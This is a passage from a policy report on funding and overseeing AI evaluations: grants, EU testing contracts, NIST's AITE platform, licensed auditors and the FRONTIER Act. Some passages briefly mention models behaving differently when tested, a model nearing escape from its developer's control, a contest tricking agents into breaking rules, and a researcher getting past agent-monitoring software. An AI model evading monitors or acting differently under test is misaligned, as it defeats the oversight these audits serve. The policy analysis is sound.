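The US government has followed some of this advice. The institute continued under new names after a change of president, and it has paid at least one outside group to build tests. NIST opened a shared testing platform in July 2026. But Congress has not written the institute into law or required audits of high-risk systems, so the compulsory part of NTIA's plan is not in place.

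### Research grants

A research grant pays a team to work on a question the team proposed. The government names a broad area, picks the best applications and usually lets the winners publish. Grants are a sensible way to fund new methods, which the field badly needs, but a poor way to find out whether a particular model is safe to release next month.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has run three grant schemes. The first is the Systemic Safety Grants, and the institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience* lists the winners. The second is the Challenge Fund, which the UK government announced in *Cutting-Edge Research on AI Security bolstered with new Challenge Fund*. The institute's *Grants* page gives the fund's terms. The third and largest is the Alignment Project, which has its own page from the institute, *The Alignment Project*.

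| Scheme | Announced | Size of each grant | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 | Up to £200,000, for 12 months | 20 projects, from more than 300 applications |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £50,000 to £200,000 | £5 million in all |
| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £50,000 to £1 million | More than 60 projects, over £27 million in all |

The Systemic Safety Grants fund projects on what happens when organisations use AI in settings such as hospitals, courts and power grids. More than 150 outside reviewers cut the applications to 82, an expert panel assessed those, and the institute chose 20. A few of the winners work on testing. An Oxford team is studying how to evaluate and certify AI agents that operate a computer, and a researcher at King's College London is evaluating how groups of agents cooperate. Other projects train union workers to spot AI risks or examine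 the privacy of smart glasses and similar devices. These projects may all be worthwhile, but only a small part of the work will give a government a test to run on the next frontier model.

The sums are also modest. *UK AI Security Institute Awards £4M Across 20 Systemic Safety Projects* (Cummings, 2026) puts the total at about £4 million. According to Computer Weekly, the government had spoken at the Seoul summit of up to £8.5 million, with further money possible for the most promising projects.

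The Challenge Fund is closer to testing, since it supports work on cyberattacks, misuse and the strength of safeguards. It is also fast by the standards of public funding. An applicant who meets each deadline should have a decision within about ten weeks, and a member of the institute's staff helps shortlisted teams improve their proposals. But the institute normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team has reported on its milestones. A university can easily wait for the money, while a new non-profit with four employees has to find at least a month's wages before the first payment arrives. Only academic institutions and non-profits can apply, which excludes commercial testing firms.

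The Alignment Project pays for research on making AI systems behave as their makers intend. It funds little testing, but it shows one way governments can raise money. The AI Security Institute's *Announcing the Alignment Project* (2025) described a fund of over £15 million. The first round awarded £27 million because other governments, charities and companies joined in, with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business among the companies. This mix of funders is probably harmless for theoretical research on alignment. But if the same coalition paid for tests of OpenAI's models, people would fairly ask whether public funding had made the tests any more independent.

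### Contracts for named tests

With a contract, the government decides which test it wants, and the tester has to deliver it. The clearest example is in the European Union. In spring 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* announced that the AI Office would soon seek contractors for €9,080,000 of work, divided into six lots. Five lots each cover a kind of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and "sociotechnical" risks, which arise from how people and institutions use AI. The sixth pays for software and cloud computing for testing AI agents.

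The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets out much the same sequence of work for each risk. The contractor first holds workshops with the AI Office to work out how a harm might come about and how capable a model would have to be to cause concern. It then adapts existing public tests to those scenarios and builds new ones that only the Commission may use. It also writes a standard procedure for assessing the risk and briefs the office on new models and incidents. When needed, the office can order red teaming or an uplift study, which measures how much better people do a task with an AI model than without it.

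FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, leads the group that won the CBRN lot. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026), its partners are SecureBio and SaferAI, with GovAI, Nemesys Insights and Equistamp as subcontractors. The work will last three years. SecureBio will add its existing Virology Capabilities Test to the Commission's framework, build new tests where there are gaps, and measure how human experts score on the same questions (SecureBio, 2026). The consultancy Technopolis Group won the contract on sociotechnical risk, which runs to the end of 2028.

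These contracts give the AI Office capacity it could not easily have built itself by August 2026, when its enforcement powers began. But the money is spread thinly. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists the CBRN lot at €1.8 million. Divided equally over three years and six organisations, that is €100,000 each a year, which might pay for one experienced researcher. The organisations will divide their time between the Commission and other clients.

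Some of those clients are developers and other governments. SecureBio had already won a contract from the American centre, and it tests models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Working for several clients helps, because a team that has just tested one company's model knows what to look for in the next. But when a regulator and the companies it regulates rely on the same few specialists, officials may struggle to get a second opinion from anyone who hasn't worked for those companies.

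Procurement rules assume that several firms will compete for the work. According to a notice on Find a Tender, the British government's procurement website, UK AISI bought a review of its risk methods for about £64,000. It awarded the contract directly, citing an "absence of competition for technical reasons". For other work, it uses a list of suppliers that the government has already approved, as it did for the contract listed on Find a Tender as *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. This is quick, but a capable group that isn't on the list may never hear of the job. In its notice *AI Strategic Business Partner*, the institute says one reason for hiring partners is to "stimulate the wider safety research marketplace", but direct awards to known suppliers will not do much to achieve that.

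A contract can also specify the wrong tests, because work that runs from early 2026 to late 2028 will have to cover models that nobody had seen when the Commission wrote the tender. The Commission can order extra tests, which reduces this risk. Keeping the new tests private makes the scores more meaningful, because developers cannot train their models on the questions. But outside researchers cannot check or reuse the questions either, so the Commission's money adds less to the field's shared methods than a grant of the same size would.

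### Prizes, computing power and training places

A prize pays only for success, and a bounty pays a set amount for each fault somebody finds. Both attract people a government would not think to hire, and together these people can try more approaches in a few weeks than any salaried team could. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a contest, supported by UK AISI, in which people made 1.8 million attempts to trick 22 AI agents into breaking their rules. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded.

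Contests work well when a judge can tell at once whether an attack has succeeded. They are much worse for slow work, such as finding out whether a model behaves differently when its input looks like a test. Such a study might take three people six months and find nothing, in which case a contest would pay them nothing. Careful organisations that have to pay staff will therefore tend not to enter. Bounties pay only for finding vulnerabilities, but a regulator may also need to know when there are none.

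Computing power is the easiest help to give. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda* estimates that a serious evaluation programme needs millions of dollars' worth a year, even if it tests only models trained by others. Most university groups can't afford this. The Alignment Project offers its grant holders cloud computing and credits for using commercial models, and NTIA had wanted the National AI Research Resource to do something similar for evaluators. But computing time doesn't cover salaries or give testers access to unreleased models. And if the credits come from a developer, the tester relies on the goodwill of a company it may have to criticise, as METR does for its free use of models.

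Training places include doctoral studentships, fellowships and placements in a national testing body. They take years to produce results, but they are the only instrument here that directly adds new testers. Recipients of grants and contracts can end up competing for the same few people. Trained testers are hard to keep, however. The Federation of American Scientists reports that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the maximum salary for nearly all US government workers, and that senior researchers earn five times as much or more. According to the Future of Life Institute, Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser at the European Parliament, complained that member states were losing experts to better-paying technology companies. People who leave for a developer's safety team may still do good work there, but the government has then paid to train testers who are no longer independent.

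### Shared test data and facilities

A benchmark becomes less useful once its questions are on the internet, because a model may have been trained on them and their answers. This problem, called contamination, means that a model may score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. It would be expensive for every tester to write and guard its own private questions, and nobody could compare the results.

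NIST's AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) offers a public alternative, with NIST as a neutral host. Under the road map that NIST (2026) published on 24 July, a data provider, such as a genetics laboratory, submits a dataset that nobody outside the organisation has seen and a task to perform on it, and a model provider submits a model. NIST runs the model on the hidden data, scores it and publishes the result with the model's name and a measure of uncertainty. The laboratory learns which model suits its work without building a testing system, and the developer can compare its model with rivals on questions that none of them were trained on.

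The platform is still very small. It opened with three tests and results from one model, and its evaluation period began in August, according to NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*. In all three tests, models analyse images, which come from quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST plans to expand the platform to hundreds of tasks over four phases but has set no dates, because the pace depends on its own capacity and on who volunteers.

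NIST's *FAQs* warn that a model's scores may not carry over to new data and that a result is not an endorsement. A bigger limitation for anyone worried about frontier models is that reading a picture of a quantum device correctly doesn't show whether a model would help a terrorist or deceive its overseers. AITE provides the shared data that NTIA asked for, but so far none of the red teaming. The same arrangement could work for more dangerous subjects, since NIST already protects submissions as controlled unclassified information, a category for material that is sensitive but not secret. However, developers would have to volunteer for tests that might embarrass them, while the tests they volunteer for now might help their sales.

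Shared software can reach more testers for less money. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use UK AISI's Inspect. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, argue that Inspect could become the standard for the whole field and greatly reduce start-up costs for new firms. The European Commission has also looked at physical and organisational facilities, and in February 2024 it invited bids for its *Pilot action for the establishment of future Union Testing Facilities in AI* (2024).

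### Which tests to buy, and which to build

A government with all these instruments still has to decide when to use them and when to rely on its own staff. Thurnherr and colleagues offer a method for making this choice, which focuses on who should design an evaluation. The designer need not be the one who runs it, although they note that evaluators often need to know how a test was built to interpret its scores.

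They describe four ways to design a test. A national testing body can design it alone, which protects secrets and keeps the work independent of companies, but is expensive and does not support other testers. The body can hire experts to design the test with it, which adds their knowledge but requires more coordination. It can fund an outside group to work independently, which encourages experiments and replication but makes quality harder to control. Or the developer can design the test, which is cheap and draws on excellent knowledge of the model, but the developer has an obvious interest in a good result.

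The paper's abstract mentions nine criteria for choosing between these, but its numbered lists contain eight. Four concern the risk: how rare the necessary subject knowledge is, how secret the information is, how urgent the test is, and how much it matters that the designer wants to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skill it takes, and how easily someone else could check that it works. The worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how far the method has become standard.

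The government then sorts the candidates in two steps. First, it rules out anyone who cannot do the work, for example because they lack a security clearance, the right biologists or enough access to the model. Second, it chooses the most suitable of the remaining candidates, weighing who would be fastest against who is independent enough for a risk of this size. If the best candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should also ask whether a public body would notice a bad test, and how soon.

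For biological weapons, the right choice of tester depends on what the government wants to know. If it fears that a model could give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, testers would need classified knowledge to judge the answers and deep access to the model to draw them out. Almost no one outside government meets both requirements, so Thurnherr and colleagues conclude that public bodies should build the test themselves.

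Now suppose the worry is that a model could help a beginner use information that is already public. An uplift study could measure this by giving two groups of novices the same harmless laboratory task, letting one group use the model, and comparing how far each gets. The researchers would need good biologists, but no secret information and no special access to a closed model. Many organisations therefore pass the first step. At the second, the size of the possible harm is a reason not to leave the work to developers. A model might also help in many ways, and nobody knows which matters most, so several teams with different ideas are better than one. Thurnherr and colleagues recommend funding several outside groups, and possibly also requiring developers to build tests that others can verify. The European contract with FAR.AI and its partners fits this advice fairly well, except that it pays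 for only one consortium.

Thurnherr and colleagues' questions also work for customer-service chatbots, which they do not discuss. A bank's chatbot, for example, might promise refunds the bank does not owe or reveal one customer's balance to another. A tester needs to know the bank's rules and some consumer law. The information is confidential but not a national-security secret, ordinary access to the chatbot is enough, and a few hundred test conversations cost little. The bank, its software supplier, a consultancy and a university could all do the work. At the second step, the bank is probably fastest, and it loses money and customers if the chatbot makes mistakes. Anyone can also check its test by comparing the chatbot's answers with the bank's written policy. So the bank should build the test and pay for it.

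Public money would still have a small role, because the bank has less reason to look for mistakes that cost it nothing, such as failing to mention a hardship scheme to customers who write poor English. With a modest grant, a university could build one set of test conversations that every bank could use to check for these mistakes.

The method is most helpful for splitting a vague topic like "biological risk" into tests that different people should build, and less helpful when its criteria conflict. An urgent test should go to whoever can finish it soonest, while a test for a catastrophic risk should go to someone independent, and the most alarming risks tend to be both urgent and catastrophic. Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is not detailed enough to make every decision, and they give no rule for weighing a month of delay against a conflict of interest, so that choice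 remains political.

### The proposal for a national AI laboratory

Grants and contracts leave the government dependent on organisations that may be busy or may close. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a more permanent option, a National AI Laboratory sponsored by the Commerce Department. It would be a federally funded research and development centre, meaning that the government would pay for it over the long term while a university or non-profit ran it. The best-known example is the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA.

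Such a laboratory could hire outside civil service rules and pay more than a government office. It would study how to measure AI models, evaluate new ones regularly, look for security flaws and respond quickly to emergencies. The testing centre at NIST would help oversee it. An expert panel cited by the Federation found that sponsors get the best results when they set the goals and let the laboratory choose the methods.

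The Federation says a prototype laboratory with a few dozen researchers and support staff might cost a few tens of millions of dollars a year. For the full version, it points to the Software Engineering Institute, a defence research centre with about 700 staff and an annual budget of around $130 million, or roughly $186,000 per employee to cover computing and buildings as well as pay. A laboratory on that budget could not match competing employers' salaries, so it would have to attract people by offering them the freedom to choose important problems and publish their results. The Federation thinks this would work, and notes that many leading researchers have sought university posts at drastically lower pay.

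The laboratory would also take time to set up. Recent centres of this kind needed about 18 months from the first announcement, and Commerce would have to show that no existing centre could meet the need. The Federation acknowledges that some centres have drifted into work beyond their original purpose, that agencies have renewed contracts without examining the alternatives closely, and that people complained of micromanagement when the Department of Energy tightened its supervision.

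The laboratory's range of tasks could draw it away from testing. Besides testing models for danger, it would help promote American AI exports and advise on which technologies to keep from foreign buyers. A finding that a leading American model was unsafe would complicate the export work, and the same department would be expecting both the test results and the export work. If independence is the aim, the prototype has an advantage besides its price, because a small laboratory could be told to do only evaluation.

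### Whether the money builds anything lasting

The most common complaint about grants is that they are too short. UK AISI's first grants lasted 12 months, which made it hard for a group to offer a skilled engineer a secure job. Groups also cannot count on another round. In March 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams* (Griffin, 2026) reported that more than 800 applicants had competed for the Alignment Project's first round and that a second would open that summer. UK AISI now says it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. A team that had planned its hiring around the second round would have had to look for other funding.

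Thurnherr and colleagues see public funding of outside testers as a way to get the field started. They suggest that for two to four years governments could fund particular projects through quickly awarded grants and take on some of the testers' legal liability, then step back and supervise a market. This makes sense if a market appears, but buyers are unlikely to pay for tests of harm to strangers, so those tests might stop when the public funding ends. Three-year contracts like the European ones are better for work that has to continue.

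Funding also changes with political priorities. The British scheme of May 2024 paid for research on misinformation, workers and public services. Ten months later, after the institute's turn towards security, the Challenge Fund put cyberattacks and misuse first. Both sets of topics are reasonable, but a group with expertise in the first would have had to change direction to win money for the second. Having several funders with different priorities offers some protection. The European tender, for example, pays for work on manipulation and sociotechnical risks, which the American centre's mandate barely covers. Signed contracts also help, since a new minister can cancel the next call for proposals much more easily than work already under way.

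A third objection is that academics write papers, while governments need people who can test a model on short notice. This is largely true of the British grants so far, but good research can become a working tool. SecureBio built its virology test before the Commission hired it, and the Commission will now use that test in its own assessments. Funders could make this more common by requiring grant holders to deliver an article and a test that runs on Inspect, with instructions.

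Cavanaugh and Camilleri raise a different problem, which is who would run the funding. They urge UK AISI not to become a research funder, because its technical staff are its most valuable asset and it should not overstretch them. They would rather the institute improve shared tools and set requirements for government purchases, with the UK Accreditation Service certifying firms that meet them. Britain has partly dealt with the workload by having its research councils run the selection for the Systemic Safety Grants. But under the Challenge Fund the institute's own researchers help to shape proposals, which leaves them less time for working on models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri object to UK AISI as the funder more than to public funding, and using a research council with a few expert advisers could address most of their concern.

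None of these instruments gives a tester access to an unreleased model. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate access on the testers' behalf, which would also let officials see the terms. However, a government that cannot compel companies to grant access can only try to persuade them, and a small non-profit with a grant still has to wait for their decision.

Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge the argument that AI companies should pay most of the cost of evaluating advanced models because they stand to gain the most from them. The case for taxpayers' money is strong for basic research and training, which benefit every tester and which no single developer would fund, but much weaker for the routine test of a profitable company's next product. A government could collect the money for routine tests from the industry and distribute it itself, or it could control who is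 allowed to do the tests and make each developer hire one of those testers.

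## The view that developers should pay for government-licensed auditors

Under this view, every large developer would have to choose and pay an outside auditor licensed by the government. The government would decide what auditors must achieve, monitor their work, and withdraw the licence of any firm that performs badly. Taxpayers would pay only for the licensing office. Two of the three main AI bills before Congress in December 2026 rely on private verifiers of this kind, and three American states have passed laws that contain parts of the idea.

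### From regulatory markets to licensed auditors

The idea comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist who has long argued that governments write technical rules too slowly. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019), she and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a market in regulation. For self-driving cars, for example, a legislature might set a maximum rate of serious accidents. Private regulators would apply for licences and choose how to meet the target. One might inspect each car maker's software, while another might collect driving data and step in when near misses became common. Every car maker would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, but could choose which one.

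Private regulators in such a market would have a reason to look for cheaper and better methods. They could also win clients by being lenient, which the licence is supposed to prevent. If cars overseen by one regulator kept crashing, the government would withdraw that regulator's licence, and it would lose all its clients at once.

The non-profit Fathom has promoted a narrower version of the same idea, the independent verification organisation (IVO), in state legislatures. An IVO assesses a developer against an outcome that the government has set and recommends corrections. The government keeps the power to write and enforce the law.

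Hadfield's approach suits cars better than frontier AI, because crashes are common enough for a government to measure their rate. Suppose a government wanted each AI developer to have less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year. By a standard statistical rule of thumb, *N* years without a catastrophe show, with 95% confidence, only that the yearly chance is below about 3/*N*. The government would need about 3,000 catastrophe-free years, added up across developers, to confirm that the industry had met the target. With five developers, that would take about 600 years. So it would have to judge auditors by their methods and by smaller failures, such as a vulnerability that an auditor missed and somebody else found a month later. Judging them this way takes much more expertise than reading accident statistics.

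### How much an audit should prove

A government that licenses auditors also has to decide how thorough an audit must be. It could use the four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that Brundage and colleagues proposed.

| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Relies heavily on information from the company and mainly assesses a particular system | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
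| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company | Recommended as a near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Takes still less for granted and covers the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Can rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol seems to belong at the first level, since METR relied on OpenAI's own questionnaire answers and benchmark scores. To reach the second level, METR would have had to check more of that material itself and look at how OpenAI uses its models internally. If a licence specified the level an auditor had to reach, readers would have some idea how far to trust the result.

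The paper also proposes that each audit finding state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions change, because a developer can change a model's filters the day after the auditors leave. Auditors would review slow-changing matters like governance periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

The auditors also need oversight, so Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit that Congress created in 2002 after Enron and WorldCom collapsed despite clean audit reports. The board sets standards for the firms that audit companies listed in the United States, inspects the largest ones every year, and can fine firms or bar them from auditing those companies. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government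 agency, approves its rules. The AI version would likewise be a non-profit with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. It could probably hire technical staff more easily and change its methods faster than a government department.

An overseer of AI auditors would probably find many bad audits, as the accounting board has, and would have a harder time proving that they were bad. In 2024 the board's staff reported serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they had inspected the year before. The rate across all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately pick many risky ones. Even so, the board had by then been operating for more than 20 years, in a profession with detailed and settled standards.

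### The laws in Illinois, California and Virginia

Of the state laws enacted in 2026, only Illinois's SB 315 requires developers to undergo outside audits. Developers must have one every year, which gives auditors customers who cannot opt out.

California passed two laws that prepare for AI audits without requiring any. SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets up a voluntary system of IVOs under the state's Government Operations Agency. The law provides for requirements on the organisations' expertise, methods and independence from the companies they assess, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). Working groups will help identify safety standards. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors with its own standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive.

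A registry is useful to a company that wants an audit but does not know which auditors to trust. But Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety audits are most effective when expectations are defined, and California is recognising auditors before anyone has settled the standards they should audit against. She sees the laws as a first step towards more compulsory audits. OpenAI also called the laws a step in the right direction, though it would prefer the federal government to impose the requirement.

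Virginia has been the most cautious. Its HB 797 provides for a study of licensing and does not yet license anyone.

These laws could support one another. Illinois has the legal duty that California lacks, and it could treat a place on California's forthcoming list of auditors as a sign of competence. But a developer that operates in both states could face two sets of expectations about the same audit, which is one reason large companies want a single federal law.

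### The FRONTIER Act applied to one developer

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would have the federal testing centre license IVOs. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) focused on another provision, which would override state laws for three years. Groups from industry, civil society and labour opposed the draft, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Industry critics thought the auditing rules were too aggressive.

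The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the parts on frontier AI and introduced them in July as the FRONTIER Act. In a release carried by Capitol Releases, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", though he wanted some flaws fixed. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists three Republicans and two Democrats among the sponsors. OpenAI backed the bill's independent audits in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

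The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) divides developers into three tiers, and developers in a higher tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
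| Large | Has also had over $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years | Register; publish a safety framework; undergo a yearly compliance audit |
| Very large | Has also had over $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in three years | Retain an IVO for continuing assessment |

Each tier above the lowest has a revenue test as well as a spending test. A company that has earned $60 billion over the past three years and spent $90 billion on developing AI falls well within the top tier, but a laboratory that had spent $90 billion of investors' money and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier and need no audit. This is a strange result for a law about catastrophic risk, since a company can train and use a dangerous model without selling it.

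If the July text became law on 1 January 2027, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days, until 30 June, to write rules for safety frameworks and for licensing IVOs. By 1 January 2028 the company would have to publish its framework, which explains how it measures catastrophic risks and decides whether to release or use a model. It would also have to hire an auditor to check that it follows the framework.

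The yearly auditor needs "demonstrated competence" but not a licence. The company may pay the auditor but cannot make the payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor gets access to any records, staff and systems it reasonably needs, though the company may require it to read sensitive material on the premises and take no notes away. The auditor's report covers whether the company substantially complied with its framework and how good its internal controls are. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

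The IVO has a harder job, because it judges whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough. To get a licence, it must submit a plan that covers its tests, how it will correct problems, its staff's qualifications and how it will keep up with new technology. The Under Secretary must find the plan adequate and the organisation independent of the AI industry. An IVO may subcontract specialist work, so a large consultancy could hold the licence and hire a group like SecureBio to do the biology work. The consultancy would remain fully responsible for the result.

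The company would have a year to retain an IVO, starting when the government first licensed one with room for a client. If that happened on 30 June 2027, the deadline would be 30 June 2028. Reports are due at least every six months, so the first might not arrive until the end of 2028, almost two years after the law was passed. That is a long time in AI, though the Under Secretary could order an earlier report once the company had retained an IVO.

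The IVO applies a standard of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which means enough protection to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe here is a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The bill has no formula for the comparison. Suppose an IVO expects a model to bring $200 billion in benefits and puts the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe at 2%. The expected loss is 2% of $5 trillion, or $100 billion, so the model passes. At 5%, the expected loss is $250 billion and it fails. No current test can distinguish a 2% chance of such a disaster from a 5% chance, and many people would consider both unacceptable. Congress would have set the outcome, as Hadfield recommends, but so loosely that honest auditors could disagree about almost any powerful model.

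Suppose the IVO sends a report on 1 October 2028. It must send it to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so that the company cannot have it softened before the government sees it. By 15 October the company must say how it will respond to the recommendations. The IVO then has seven days to give its opinion on whether that response is enough. By 31 October the company must send the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted version of the original report. If a later discovery showed that the report was wrong, the IVO would have to send a correction within seven days.

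Suppose that in November the IVO finds that a model used inside the company is close to escaping the company's control, and concludes that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The IVO must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary may then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days, but must first give the company a chance to fix the problem if there is time. The company can demand a hearing, at which the Secretary has to justify the order. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

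Fines for ordinary violations, such as refusing the IVO access, can reach $1 million per violation per day. Our company earns about $55 million a day, so it might well accept a fine like that for a while to protect a profitable launch, although a court can also order it to comply. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

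A company is not automatically fined for rejecting an IVO's recommendations. It has to answer them on time and truthfully, and the IVO can state that the answer is inadequate. But if the danger is serious without being imminent, it is unclear who would make the company act. The Under Secretary's rules might fill this gap. Otherwise, the scheme would depend on embarrassing the company into acting, and the redactions would limit that embarrassment.

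Employees might notice problems that the auditors miss. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report a violation. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, instead criticises the sponsors for dropping the June draft's protections for people who reported safety incidents. Members of the public, including employees, could report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, but an employee who did so could lose their job. Restoring those protections would cost little and would help the IVOs, who could follow up on employees' reports.

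### What the revised bill changed

The July bill overrode state law on a narrower range of subjects than the June draft, but without a time limit. It barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosures, outside audits or incident reports. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect children and decide which systems their own agencies buy. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists among the clause's targets Illinois's SB 315, New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law that makes frontier developers publish safety frameworks. Illinois could therefore have lost its yearly audits as soon as the bill passed, up to a year before the federal audits began. California's voluntary system and its registry would probably have survived, since neither imposes duties on developers.

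Trahan's revised version, which was before Congress by early December, no longer overrides stronger state laws. The other two main bills share this shift, which Hashim and colleagues call "remarkable". The revised bill keeps the IVOs and the government's power to block dangerous models, but it sets no binding federal safety standards, so the auditors would still have considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe enough. Obernolte, who led the July version with Trahan, is not formally attached to the new one, though Trahan says they are still talking.

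The change protects Illinois's audits and lets other states go further than Congress. It also removes much of what companies stood to gain from a federal law, since they would need a federal auditor in addition to any that the states require. A future version could let one audit satisfy both levels of government if it met the stricter standard.

### Choosing a lenient auditor

A licensed auditor still has a reason to please the developer, because the developer picks the auditor and can replace it. That reason may be especially strong in AI because the market would be so small. If five developers hired four IVOs between them, three of the IVOs would have only one client each, and would lose all their income from this work if that client left.

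The July bill partly deals with this. An IVO can lose its licence if a model it has verified turns out to lack adequate protection. It can defend itself by showing that it reported the problem and recommended a fix that would have worked but that the developer failed to make. This gives it a strong reason to put every serious problem in writing, even if that annoys the client. The Under Secretary can also order another assessment to check the IVO's findings. Fathom and other supporters of IVOs rely on the threat of losing a licence to keep auditors honest, since an IVO needs one to sell its services.

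However, the threat depends on the government's ability to carry it out. Most lenient auditors' clients would never cause a catastrophe, and without one an official would have to prove that the auditor's judgement had been unreasonable. The government also could not easily close one of only three or four firms if the others had no room for its clients. The Under Secretary might then fine or warn the firm and let it continue, as regulators often do with large accounting firms. But the July bill has no fines for IVOs, even though it forbids them to lie in their reports. A scale of lesser penalties would make the threat more believable.

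Making it harder to switch auditors would also help. Listed American companies have to announce a change of financial auditor and disclose certain disagreements with the old one. The July bill has no such rule for IVOs. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors. They also call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits, which suggests that they don't expect these safeguards alone to be enough.

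Developers may choose their auditors before licensing begins. The White House task force's deadline for hiring outside safety auditors is 31 December 2026, and no federal licence will exist by then. Replacing an auditor that has spent a year learning a company's systems is expensive, so these early choices could last, and a licensing office might feel pressure to approve the auditors already doing the work.

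### Checking paperwork

An audit can show that a company followed its procedures without showing that the procedures work. The yearly audit in the July bill could have this problem because it checks the company against a framework that the company wrote. If the framework calls for software that monitors AI agents, the auditor can confirm that the company installed it. The METR researcher inside Anthropic got past this kind of software, but an auditor who only read the records would probably have marked it as present and in use.

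Supporters of IVOs have a good answer in principle, because an IVO must assess whether the safeguards are adequate and may run any tests in its approved plan. The federal rules on frameworks would also prevent a company from passing its yearly audit by promising almost nothing. But if the Under Secretary's minimum requirements also let an IVO read documents without testing anything, developers will probably choose that cheaper kind of assessment.

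The rules could prevent this by requiring some adversarial testing in every assessment, with the IVO choosing the targets. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that auditors should be able to define their own measures, not just confirm the ones a company has selected. A licensing office could then compare IVOs by planting known faults in a test system and seeing which auditors found them. This would provide the kind of measurable outcome that Hadfield's approach needs. It would quickly identify auditors that hardly looked, but it would not show whether an auditor could find an entirely new danger.

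### Liability shields

The word "shield" covers two different protections. Some proposals would protect a developer whose model had passed an audit. An early version of California's SB 813, for example, would have given such a developer a defence in lawsuits over injuries the model caused. This defence gives developers a strong incentive to volunteer for an audit, but it also gives them more reason to pay for a lenient certificate, and it leaves injured people worse off if the auditor was wrong.

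The July FRONTIER Act protects the auditor instead, and the developer can still be sued. Victims of a catastrophe generally cannot sue a licensed IVO that assessed the model. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", which the plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. As a matter of law, an IVO that followed the rules and the Under Secretary's recommendations has not committed such misconduct. A bank that lost $2 billion in an AI-driven cyberattack could not recover it from the IVO even by showing deliberate wrongdoing, because the exception does not cover financial or property losses.

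Auditors could be less careful if the most they can lose is their licence. Suppose an extra week of testing costs $200,000 and lowers by one in a thousand the chance of missing a flaw that would cause $10 billion of damage. The week is worth $10 million to the public. An auditor that had to pay for the damage would have a strong reason to do the extra testing. If it could lose only its licence, worth perhaps $25 million in future profits, the week would be worth $25,000 to it, and it would probably stop testing.

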